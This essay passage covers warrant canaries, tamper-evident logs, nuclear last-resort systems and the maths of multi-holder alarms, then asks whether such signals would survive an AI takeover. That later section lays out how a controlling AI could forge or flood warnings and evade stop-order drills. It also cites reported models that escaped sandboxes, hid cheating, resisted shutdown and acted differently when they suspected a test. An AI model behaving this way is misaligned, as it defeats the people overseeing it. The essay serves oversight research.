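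This is good evidence that Reddit had received a secret request. Reddit had promised to warn people, and Huffman could easily have denied it if the omission had been a mistake. But readers couldn't tell when in the previous fourteen months the request had arrived. They also couldn't tell what kind it was, because the government's rules bar a company that has received one kind of national security request from saying that it hasn't received another. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2016) wrote in *Reddit's Warrant Canary Just Died* that such a request can affect one user or millions, and that he couldn't think of anything useful to do with the information. Just Security replied that people were at least asking questions they would not otherwise have known to ask.

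### The legal theory

EFF's argument that canaries are legal starts from the fact that a gag order applies only once a company has received it. Until then, the company may truthfully say that it has received nothing. Afterwards, a court can order the company to keep quiet, but removing the statement is a way of keeping quiet. To keep the statement up, the government would have to make the company publish something false. American courts rarely let the government force people to speak. One court held that New Hampshire could not make its citizens display "Live Free or Die" on their licence plates. When courts have allowed compelled statements, such as health warnings on cigarettes, they have tended to require that they be true.

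EFF wrote in 2014 that no court had upheld a warrant canary. Reddit's case didn't settle the matter, because the government apparently never tried to make the company keep its canary. Wexler (2014) argued in *Warrant Canaries and Disclosure by Design* that courts should apply their strictest test to orders that force a company to lie, but that orders to keep a canary would probably pass that test if gag orders did.

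Later decisions have mostly favoured governments. The FBI refused to let Twitter publish a range, such as 1–99, for the number of surveillance orders it had received in half a year. In 2023 a federal appeals court sided with the government, which EFF called a new low in judicial deference on national security. The Supreme Court declined to hear the company's appeal in January 2024, according to SCOTUSblog's *X Corp. v. Garland*. Neither court decided whether the government can force a company to lie. Australia went further in 2015 and made it an offence to disclose the "existence or non-existence" of a warrant to spy on journalists, according to Boing Boing's *Australia outlaws warrant canaries* (2015). The Open University's *Resisting Access Requests* warns that even silently removing a canary is not legal everywhere.

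The theory also depends on a court protecting the company from the government. That protection is weakest when outsiders need it most, because someone who has seized power and controls the courts can order everyone to keep publishing.

### Why Canary Watch ended

In 2015, EFF and four partners started Canary Watch, a project that listed warrant canaries and monitored them for changes. The list grew from 11 to almost 70 in about a year, and then the partners closed the project. EFF wrote that it had achieved its goals and that no government had asked them to stop, but also that the canaries had been hard to interpret. Companies updated them weeks late or forgot about them, changed their wording slightly, or moved them to a different web address. Some canaries disappeared and came back unchanged, and others vanished along with the whole website. The project had many false alarms, and checking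 the canaries automatically was difficult because almost every one had its own format.

Observers also suspected a secret order when Apple dropped a canary in September 2014, but Wexler thinks Apple had probably just changed the format of its report.

A change in a reported number can be clearer than a missing sentence. The social network Pinterest reported "National security: 0" until 2015, when it changed the entry to "0–249". Companies that have received national security requests may report them in bands of 250, but those that have received none can say zero. EFF therefore saw a strong implication that Pinterest had received at least one. The band is less informative if a company has always used it. *Legal Transparency Report* (2026), from ISRG, the non-profit behind Let's Encrypt, which issues the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, gives "0–249" for the second half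 of 2025. Readers would need ISRG's earlier reports to know whether that was a change. The same report contains a much plainer canary, which states that no government agency anywhere has ever asked ISRG to put a back door in its systems. *National Security*, from Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, is easier to read, with "None" for every half-year from 2020 to mid-2025. After such a long run, a blank would be conspicuous, as was the parade that China cancelled in 1971.

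### Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

A canary depends on somebody deciding to stop publishing, whereas a public log makes it hard for anyone to change a record after publishing it. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, a system Google engineers designed after hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate company, in 2011. The hackers issued themselves a false certificate for Google, which someone used to spy on people in Iran. Browsers accept certificates from many companies, so Google had no easy way to find out that one of them had issued a certificate in its name. Certificate Transparency puts certificates in public logs that anyone can search.

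The logs use hash functions, which turn a text of any length into a short string of characters called a hash. Changing a single letter of the text gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash under the functions these logs use. Suppose a log has four entries, A, B, C and D. The operator hashes each entry, then hashes A's and B's hashes together, does the same for C and D, and hashes those two results together to get the root. If someone later alters B, B's hash changes, so the hash for the pair A and B changes, and so does the root. Anyone who kept the old root will notice. In a log with a million entries, a user can check that a particular entry is there with only about 20 hashes.

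The operator signs each root it publishes. As the log grows, it can prove that a new root covers all the old root's entries in the same order, so users can tell that the operator has only added entries.

However, a dishonest operator could keep two versions of the log, showing a victim's browser one with a false certificate and Google one without it. Each version would pass every check on its own, but their roots would differ. Google and the victim would discover the trick only if they, or people acting for them, compared roots. The operator's signatures on both roots would then prove that it had cheated. This is why independent observers have to exchange copies of the roots, and why Google's browser, Chrome, requires proof that a certificate is in logs run by at least two different operators.

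In September 2015 Google found in the logs a certificate for google.com that it had never requested. Symantec, a large security company, had issued it. The company blamed internal testing, dismissed the employees responsible and reported 23 such test certificates. Google found several more in the logs within minutes. Symantec looked again and counted 164 for other people's domains and 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered.

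Google recognised that the certificate was false because it knew which certificates it had ordered. The log entry itself looked ordinary, and its hashes were correct. Likewise, if a minister under someone's control falsely records that he awarded a contract on merit, a log will preserve the entry but will not show that it is false.

A log would be most useful against a ruler who wants to alter old records, for example to change a company's listed owner before an inquiry begins. Hungary's procurement authority could make its website harder to search, but if foreign universities had already copied a log, they would have noticed any change to it. Such a log would still omit any contract that officials never entered. Certificate Transparency deals with omissions by having browsers reject certificates that aren't logged. A country could similarly make public contracts void until they appear in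 the log, though this would work only as long as its courts enforced the rule.

### Letters to submarine commanders

Britain and the Soviet Union both prepared for a nuclear attack that would destroy the government before it could order a response. Each new British prime minister writes letters telling the commanders of the country's four nuclear-armed submarines what to do if that happens. The letters stay sealed on board.

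Officials have confirmed very little about the letters of last resort. In 2015 the Ministry of Defence confirmed that they exist and said it keeps them only until new ones replace them. Pashby (2026), in *Command options for PMs’ apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held*, describes a further request in July 2026, when Andy Burnham was succeeding Keir Starmer. The ministry replied that it held no documents showing what options a prime minister has.

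The options people usually quote come from the historian Peter Hennessy, who heard them from an unnamed "veteran nuclear planner". According to Arms Control Wonk's *MAD nukes and Englishmen* (2007), they are to serve under American command, go to Australia, retaliate, or let the commander use his own judgement. James Acton, who wrote the article, had also heard senior naval figures suggest that a commander might use his own judgement even if the letter told him to retaliate.

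Reports differ on how a commander would establish that Britain had fallen. *Letters of last resort*, an online encyclopedia article, cites a May 1983 Cabinet Office brief for the older Polaris submarines. The brief required either an evident nuclear attack or four hours without any naval communications. Hennessy describes a slower check, in which the commander listens for *Today*, the BBC's morning radio news programme. The Independent quotes him calling this the final check and saying that the number of days the programme must be off the air is highly secret.

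Hackaday's *Radio Apocalypse* (2023) says that the commander was supposed to listen on long wave, at 198 kHz, and asks how he could tell a catastrophe from a storm, a power cut or a faulty radio. The BBC closed that service on 27 June 2026, according to The Irish Times' *BBC shuts down long wave radio service after almost a century* (2026), so a commander who relied on it alone would have heard nothing after that. But the BBC had said in 2022 that it expected to close the service, which gave the Navy plenty of time to choose another check if it needed one. Thin Pinstriped Line's *The bomber will always get through* (2024) argues that the letters matter far less than people suppose.

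### Perimeter

The Soviet system, Perimeter, went into service in 1985. The commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, said in 2011 that it still existed. Most of the details come from former Soviet officers, especially Valery Yarynich, who worked on it, and from the journalist David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009).

On their account, the leadership could activate Perimeter in a crisis. Sensors would then monitor for the flash, radiation and ground shock of nuclear explosions, while other equipment checked whether the leadership could still communicate. If bombs had gone off and the links were dead, a small crew in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would fly over the country and radio launch orders to the nuclear missiles below. Hoffman reports that Soviet planners considered a fully automatic system but kept people in the final step, although some Western writers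 have described Perimeter as a machine that would fire by itself.

A hidden seizure of power would trigger neither the British letters nor Perimeter. The BBC would still broadcast *Today*, no bombs would fall, and the leadership's telephones would work. A faction that controlled a prime minister could even have him write new letters, and the Navy would destroy the old ones as usual.

Unlike warrant canaries, the letters give a particular person instructions to act. A prime minister writes them while free to do so and puts them out of an enemy's reach. A central bank governor could do the same on a smaller scale. For example, he might arrange for a foreign bank that holds his country's gold to freeze large transfers if he misses a monthly meeting abroad.

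### Twelve people who publish every month

One person's missed statement is weak evidence, because people get ill and forget things. Several people missing the same month is much stronger evidence. Suppose twelve people who might notice a seizure early, such as judges, auditors and newspaper editors, each publish a monthly statement that nobody is telling them how to do their jobs. Each misses 2% of months for innocent reasons. If at least three miss the same month, outsiders treat it as an alarm.

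If each holder lapses with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least three lapses is:

1 − [(1 − p)¹² + 12p(1 − p)¹¹ + 66p²(1 − p)¹⁰]

The terms in square brackets are the chances of no lapses, exactly one and exactly two. There are 12 ways to choose one holder and 66 ways to choose a pair. With p = 0.02, the result is about 0.15%, so a false alarm would occur about once in 54 years. Now suppose that a seizure would silence each holder with a probability of 40%, because some would find out and stop publishing while others would notice nothing or be too frightened to stop. With p = 0.4, the result is about 92%. The choice of three is a compromise:

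| Lapses needed for an alarm | False alarms, share of months | Chance of detecting a seizure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.5% | 99.8% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 98% |
| 3 | 0.15% | 92% |
| 4 | 0.007% | 77% |

With three holders, an alarm is about 600 times as likely after a seizure as without one. Such an alarm would raise the probability of a seizure from 1% to about 86%, whereas a lapse by a single holder would raise it only to 17%.

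These figures depend heavily on the holders being independent. Suppose all twelve publish on the same website, and it is down on publication day in 1% of months. False alarms then rise from 0.15% to about 1.15% of months, and an alarm raises the probability of a seizure only to about 45%. The end of long wave radio is a real example of a shared cause. *United Kingdom* (mediumwave.info, 2026) lists three transmitters, at Droitwich, Westerglen and Burghead, that the BBC planned to close on the same day. Anyone who treated them as independent holders would have had an alarm from a single decision.

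Dependence can also make a seizure harder to detect. If the twelve always act together, perhaps because they all follow the same lawyer's advice, they will all lapse in 2% of ordinary months and 40% of the time after a seizure. Each person is as likely to lapse as before, but observing all twelve now provides no more evidence than observing one.

The seizer may also be able to make some of the holders continue. If the others still lapse with a probability of 40%, the chance of an alarm falls as follows:

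| Holders forced to continue | Chance of an alarm after a seizure |
|---|---|
| 0 | 92% |
| 3 | 77% |
| 6 | 46% |
| 9 | 6% |
| 10 or more | 0% |

He doesn't need to threaten anyone if he can imitate them, either by stealing the passwords they use to publish or by using an AI system that copies their writing and voices. If he controls all twelve, he can make sure nobody ever misses a month. The system is then worse than useless, because an outsider who still trusted it would lower their estimate of the probability of a seizure from 1% to less than 0.1% after a month in which everyone published.

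Someone could also attack the system by raising false alarms. Three holders from the same party could stop publishing when it loses an election, and after a few such alarms people would ignore a real one.

### Making a signal that works

Canary holders must be able to fall silent easily. Ladar Levison, who ran the email service Lavabit, shut it down in 2013 after he received secret orders for customer data, and wrote that the law prevented him from explaining. Journalists soon guessed why, since people rarely close a business without a serious reason, but few people would make that sacrifice. Each canary statement should expire automatically unless its holder renews it, so that the holder can give the warning by doing nothing. Because a holder might also forget to renew, one holder isn't enough.

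The statements have to be hard to forge. Some of the canaries that EFF tracked were digitally signed, and some quoted the day's headlines to show that they hadn't been prepared months ahead. These precautions stop an impostor who lacks the holder's signing key, but not someone who forces the holder to sign at gunpoint. It would help if the holders regularly travelled abroad and answered unexpected questions in private. Wexler describes a similar check for computer systems, in which a customer pays an outside firm to request his data regularly and see whether the requests set off the alarm as they should.

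To be independent, the holders should have different employers and political loyalties, and publish in different ways. At least three of them need to be beyond the seizer's reach, or the group can't raise an alarm. But holders who live abroad are safer partly because they are further from the events, so they may not notice that anything has happened. A mixture is probably best, with some holders close enough to find out and others who can safely stop publishing when a friend at home tells them to.

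Everyone also has to know in advance what a lapse means. In August 2018 the cloud storage company SpiderOak replaced its canary with a transparency report, then said the canary had only changed. Schneier (2018), in *SpiderOak's Warrant Canary Died*, objected that a change is how a canary gives its warning. He concluded that nobody knew whether the company had received a secret letter or misunderstood its own signal. SpiderOak could have avoided the confusion by announcing the change several months earlier, as the BBC did with long wave. A group of twelve would need written rules on how late a statement can be and how a holder can resign. The rules should also specify who will respond to an alarm and how, for example by freezing the state's foreign accounts until a judge from another country has spoken to the president alone.

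## Whether canaries and tripwires would work after an AI takeover

AI researchers also write about canaries and tripwires, but they usually mean warning signs that appear before an AI system takes control. A signal that still worked afterwards would be much harder to create, because the AI system might run the networks that carry it and be able to imitate the people who send it.

### Warnings before a takeover

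In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed tripwires for AI systems under development. Developers test the system, possibly without its knowledge, and a mechanism shuts it down if the tests find signs of danger, such as an attempt to contact the outside world. *Artificial Canaries* (2021), by Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone, uses "canaries" to mean research milestones that suggest a much larger change in AI is coming. It proposes that experts map which abilities depend on which others, so that governments can watch for the ones that would unlock many more.

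AI companies have written similar ideas into their safety policies. They promise extra protections when a model becomes dangerous enough to reach a threshold, but they can also change the policy. In August 2026, as its models reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking, OpenAI admitted that its rules were out of date and began rewriting them, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) while it strengthened its safeguards.

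Outsiders see only part of how companies apply these policies. In a 2026 report, Anthropic judged the overall risk from its models to be very low but higher than before, and it removed some passages from the public version. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European law, covers released models but only sometimes covers models used solely inside the company. Forethought expects a secret loyalty to start in those internal models.

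Tripwires, research milestones and company thresholds are all meant to give people time to act, and none is designed for people who have already lost control. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, uses 25 expert interviews to assess how hard it will be to audit AI systems, monitor them and investigate incidents after they happen. But after a takeover, there may be nobody with the authority to open an investigation.

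### What a controlling AI could do to a signal

Suppose the chief engineer of a large dam publishes a statement every month that her staff, and not the software, decide when to open the gates. An AI system then quietly takes over the dam. It has several ways to deal with her, and each calls for a different remedy:

| What the AI could do | What would help most | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
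| Forge her statement | Meeting her in person | Few people can meet her, and not often |
| Threaten or bribe her | Another holder in a rival state | The foreigner knows much less about the dam |
| Block her messages, or show each reader a different version | Paper copies sent by hand | Paper is slow and reaches few people |
| Convince people that she is unreliable | A water gauge that no network reaches | People may distrust whoever reads the gauge |
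| Bury her warning among false alarms | Accepting only warnings that someone delivers in person | Real warnings become harder to send too |

Paper records are useful mainly because nobody can alter thousands of them at once from a distance. An AI system could change an old land register only by getting people or robots into every archive that held a copy. But a record printed from a screen the AI controls would include anything the AI had falsified.

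The main weakness of meeting the engineer in person is that she relies on her screens. If the software falsely attributes a decision to her staff, she will sincerely reassure the visitor. Pairing a human witness with an instrument helps because a mechanical gauge beside the dam could reveal that the gates had opened when her records show them closed, though it couldn't show who gave the order.

A holder in a rival state is the hardest to threaten, and that state's government would gladly publish the warning. But it would gladly publish a false one too, so people in the affected country might dismiss a true warning as propaganda. The two countries' holders are also not independent if both rely on the same AI supplier.

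The easiest way to defeat a warning system may be to flood it with false alarms. If investigators can check 20 warnings a month and receive 1,000, of which one is real, they have a 2% chance of checking the real one. If accepting only warnings delivered in person cuts the total to 50, including the real one, the chance rises to 40%.

Even a genuine warning may achieve little if people receive it separately. In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, describes the political scientist Naunihal Singh's account of military coups, in which soldiers mostly want to be on the winning side, so plotters try to make everyone expect the coup to succeed. One tactic is to gather the senior commanders, announce that they have all agreed, and watch as nobody objects.

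An AI system that wanted to stay hidden would need people to share the belief that nothing had happened. People are more willing to act when they know that others have seen the same evidence, as with the Montesinos tape in Peru. The engineer would therefore do better to show the gauge to a room full of officials than to write to each of them.

### Ordering a system to stop

People could also test their control directly by ordering an AI system to stop or to reverse a decision, then checking from outside whether it does. For example, a court could cancel a contract that a ministry's system had awarded, and auditors could ask the supplier's bank whether the payments had ended. This resembles Dahl's comparison of what happens with and without an order.

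A stop order can fail even when nobody has seized power. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that on 20 September 2026 an internal OpenAI model found a gap in the filters that kept it offline and contacted an outside chatbot. A monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

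That November, OpenAI described a central halt system for its research computers. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), AI monitors read the reasoning and actions of a model in training and, if they find a serious problem, send the training job's identification number to Control Room. When the job next requests more output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it doesn't. The software temporarily stores earlier permissions, which causes the delay.

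The halt system is one of several safeguards that OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out on 18 November. Another is close to Bostrom's original tripwire. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reports that OpenAI trains its models offline and that a job stops automatically if monitors detect that the model has reached the internet.

Control Room has two features that would be valuable in a test of who is in charge. It doesn't depend on the model's obedience, because the software stops producing output whether or not the model would agree. And if Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses every request until Control Room is working again. The models therefore need continuing permission to run, much as a canary statement needs regular renewal.

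Outsiders would still learn less from a successful halt than OpenAI would. It would show that whoever holds the switch can stop the research computers, but an executive who had seized power with the company's AI would hold that switch. The order would not reach a copy of the model on someone else's servers. Outsiders would also have to take OpenAI's word that the job had stopped, unless an inspector could check independently, for example with a separate electricity meter at the data centre, though stopping a small job might barely change the reading.

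Outsiders can't rely on asking the AI system whether it has complied. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models in one set of hacking exercises cheated and that most would not admit it when asked. Records are better evidence, but only if the system can't change them. Rein (2026) thinks in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that current systems are still fairly bad at hiding what they do, and advises developers to protect the software that records an AI's actions as carefully as their most sensitive systems.

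### Why small orders prove little

An AI system that has taken control has good reason to obey nearly every order, because it only needs to refuse those that would end its control. Refusing to correct a spelling mistake or cancel a minor purchase would expose it without any benefit.

Suppose people think there is a 10% chance that an AI system is in control. The table uses invented figures for how likely it is to obey:

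| Order | Obeys if the AI is in control | Obeys if people are in control | Chance of AI control if it obeys | Chance of AI control if it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minor one | 98% | 98% | 10% | 10% |
| A major one that it thinks is real | 10% | 98% | 1% | 83% |
| A major one that it thinks is a drill | 80% | 98% | 8% | 53% |

If the estimated chance of a takeover is 10%, seeing the system obey a thousand minor orders would leave it at 10%, because a system in control would obey them as readily as one that wasn't. Its response to a single major order could almost settle the question, provided the system believes that people mean it.

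Refusal is strong evidence here only because ordinary systems in the table hardly ever refuse. Real systems may refuse more often. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a September 2025 research round-up, describes experiments in which several leading models resisted a shutdown so that they could finish a task, and some disabled the shutdown program in 89% of cases. Those models had not seized power. If 30% of ordinary systems refused a major order for similar reasons, a refusal would raise the chance of AI control from 10% to only 25%.

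People might also test the wrong systems. Davidson points out on AXRP that someone with secretly loyal military AI might need only a tenth of the systems to be loyal, if the rest did nothing in a crisis. A drill on one randomly chosen system would then have a 90% chance of missing the loyal ones. Testing 20 would have an 88% chance of including at least one, but a loyal system would also obey the drill's order if it didn't threaten its master.

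The most informative order is probably to replace the AI system with a competitor's and delete the old one. An AI that wants to keep control can't treat this as a minor loss. If it complies, people have removed it from that role whether or not their suspicion was right, though they would still have to check for copies and for hidden loyalties in the replacement. But a government that depends on one system to run its hospitals or electricity grid may be unable to give this order, and it would be better to find that out before anyone suspects a takeover.

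### Drills that the system recognises

A drill is less disruptive than a real replacement because people plan to switch the system back on. But a controlling AI can safely obey a drill if it recognises it as one, and current models often identify situations as possible tests.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published evidence on this on 2 December 2026. Its tests included a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of the runs in one test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts. OpenAI found in its own tests that agents wrote down much less of their reasoning when they knew they were being monitored.

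A small experiment suggests that suspecting a test can sometimes change what a model does. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 still cheated on another task, which had not been built as a trap.

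In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic's method found that Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. If it behaved better, people who rely on drills will think it more obedient than it is.

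The people running a drill may also fail to notice that a system has evaded it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, add that some are weakening faster than they expected. In one simulation, researchers asked models to break out of a sandbox while a monitor watched only their actions. Ifeng (凤凰网) reports that Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

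That figure comes from tests with Mythos 5.2's safeguards switched off, and it excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. Taking over a government would presumably be more complicated than escaping a weak sandbox, but a system that already ran the government might need to do very little to evade a drill.

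A model can also mistake the real world for a test. During an AISI hacking exercise in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who were not involved. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often decided, for bad reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said real people would be harmed. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think nothing is real. People should therefore give a failed drill much more weight than a passed one.

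An AI's inability to tell a test from a real event could help people who want to test it. Suppose a government gives a hundred major stop orders, and only one of them is real. An AI that can't tell which one is real will be discovered at the first drill if it refuses them all, and will lose control at the real order if it obeys them all. The method works only if the drills look exactly like the real order. AISI has made some progress by imitating the daily work of a coding agent inside an AI company, and reports that models considered the possibility of a test much less often there than in an earlier testing framework.

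### Whether finding out late would still help

Skeptics of late detection can argue that a canary helps only if people can respond effectively to its warning. Kokotajlo argued that people may lose the ability to change the outcome years before any visible takeover. Forethought adds that the leader of a successful AI-enabled coup could replace even his closest allies with AI and use it to preserve his goals indefinitely. If the coup took place in the country with the most advanced AI, he might come to control the rest of the world, leaving no rival state where a canary holder could live. An alarm might even do harm by showing the ruler who his opponents were.

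The counterargument is that many takeovers would probably be incomplete. Davidson gives the example of a military government in Ghana that handed power back because so many parts of society were dissatisfied and would not cooperate. Until AI can replace the people who repair power lines and deliver spare parts, a system in control of a government still needs them, and they could stop working if they knew about the takeover.

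Control may also be limited to one supplier or one country. Forethought recommends that armies buy AI from several independent companies and that no single person be able to direct enough of it to stage a coup. Governments that had done this could rely on other companies' models if they discovered a secret loyalty in one company's. If an AI system controlled only one country, foreign governments could refuse to sell that country chips, provided they found out before they came to depend on the same system.

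Davidson's account of coups gives another reason to think a late discovery could help. A tenth of an army can defeat the rest because the other soldiers don't know that most of their comrades also oppose the coup. A convincing public signal could show them this, even long after the plotters appear to have won. It would do much less against an army of robots, which don't decide whom to obey by guessing what the other robots will do.

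If a takeover is hidden, that is some evidence that people still have some power. An AI system that forges an engineer's statements presumably does so because it fears what people would do if they knew. The inference isn't certain, because the system might just find secrecy easier than a fight it would win.

Late detection could therefore be worth paying for even if it usually came too late. Suppose, again with invented figures, that people could still reverse one hidden takeover in five, and that they would reverse half of those if they found out about them and none if they didn't. A signal that detected 92% of takeovers, like the group of twelve monthly publishers, would then lead people to reverse about 9% of all hidden takeovers. That share is small, but twelve monthly statements cost very little. The share would fall as AI took over more of the work that people could otherwise refuse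 to do, so a signal that took a year to reach them might be worth much less than one that took a month.
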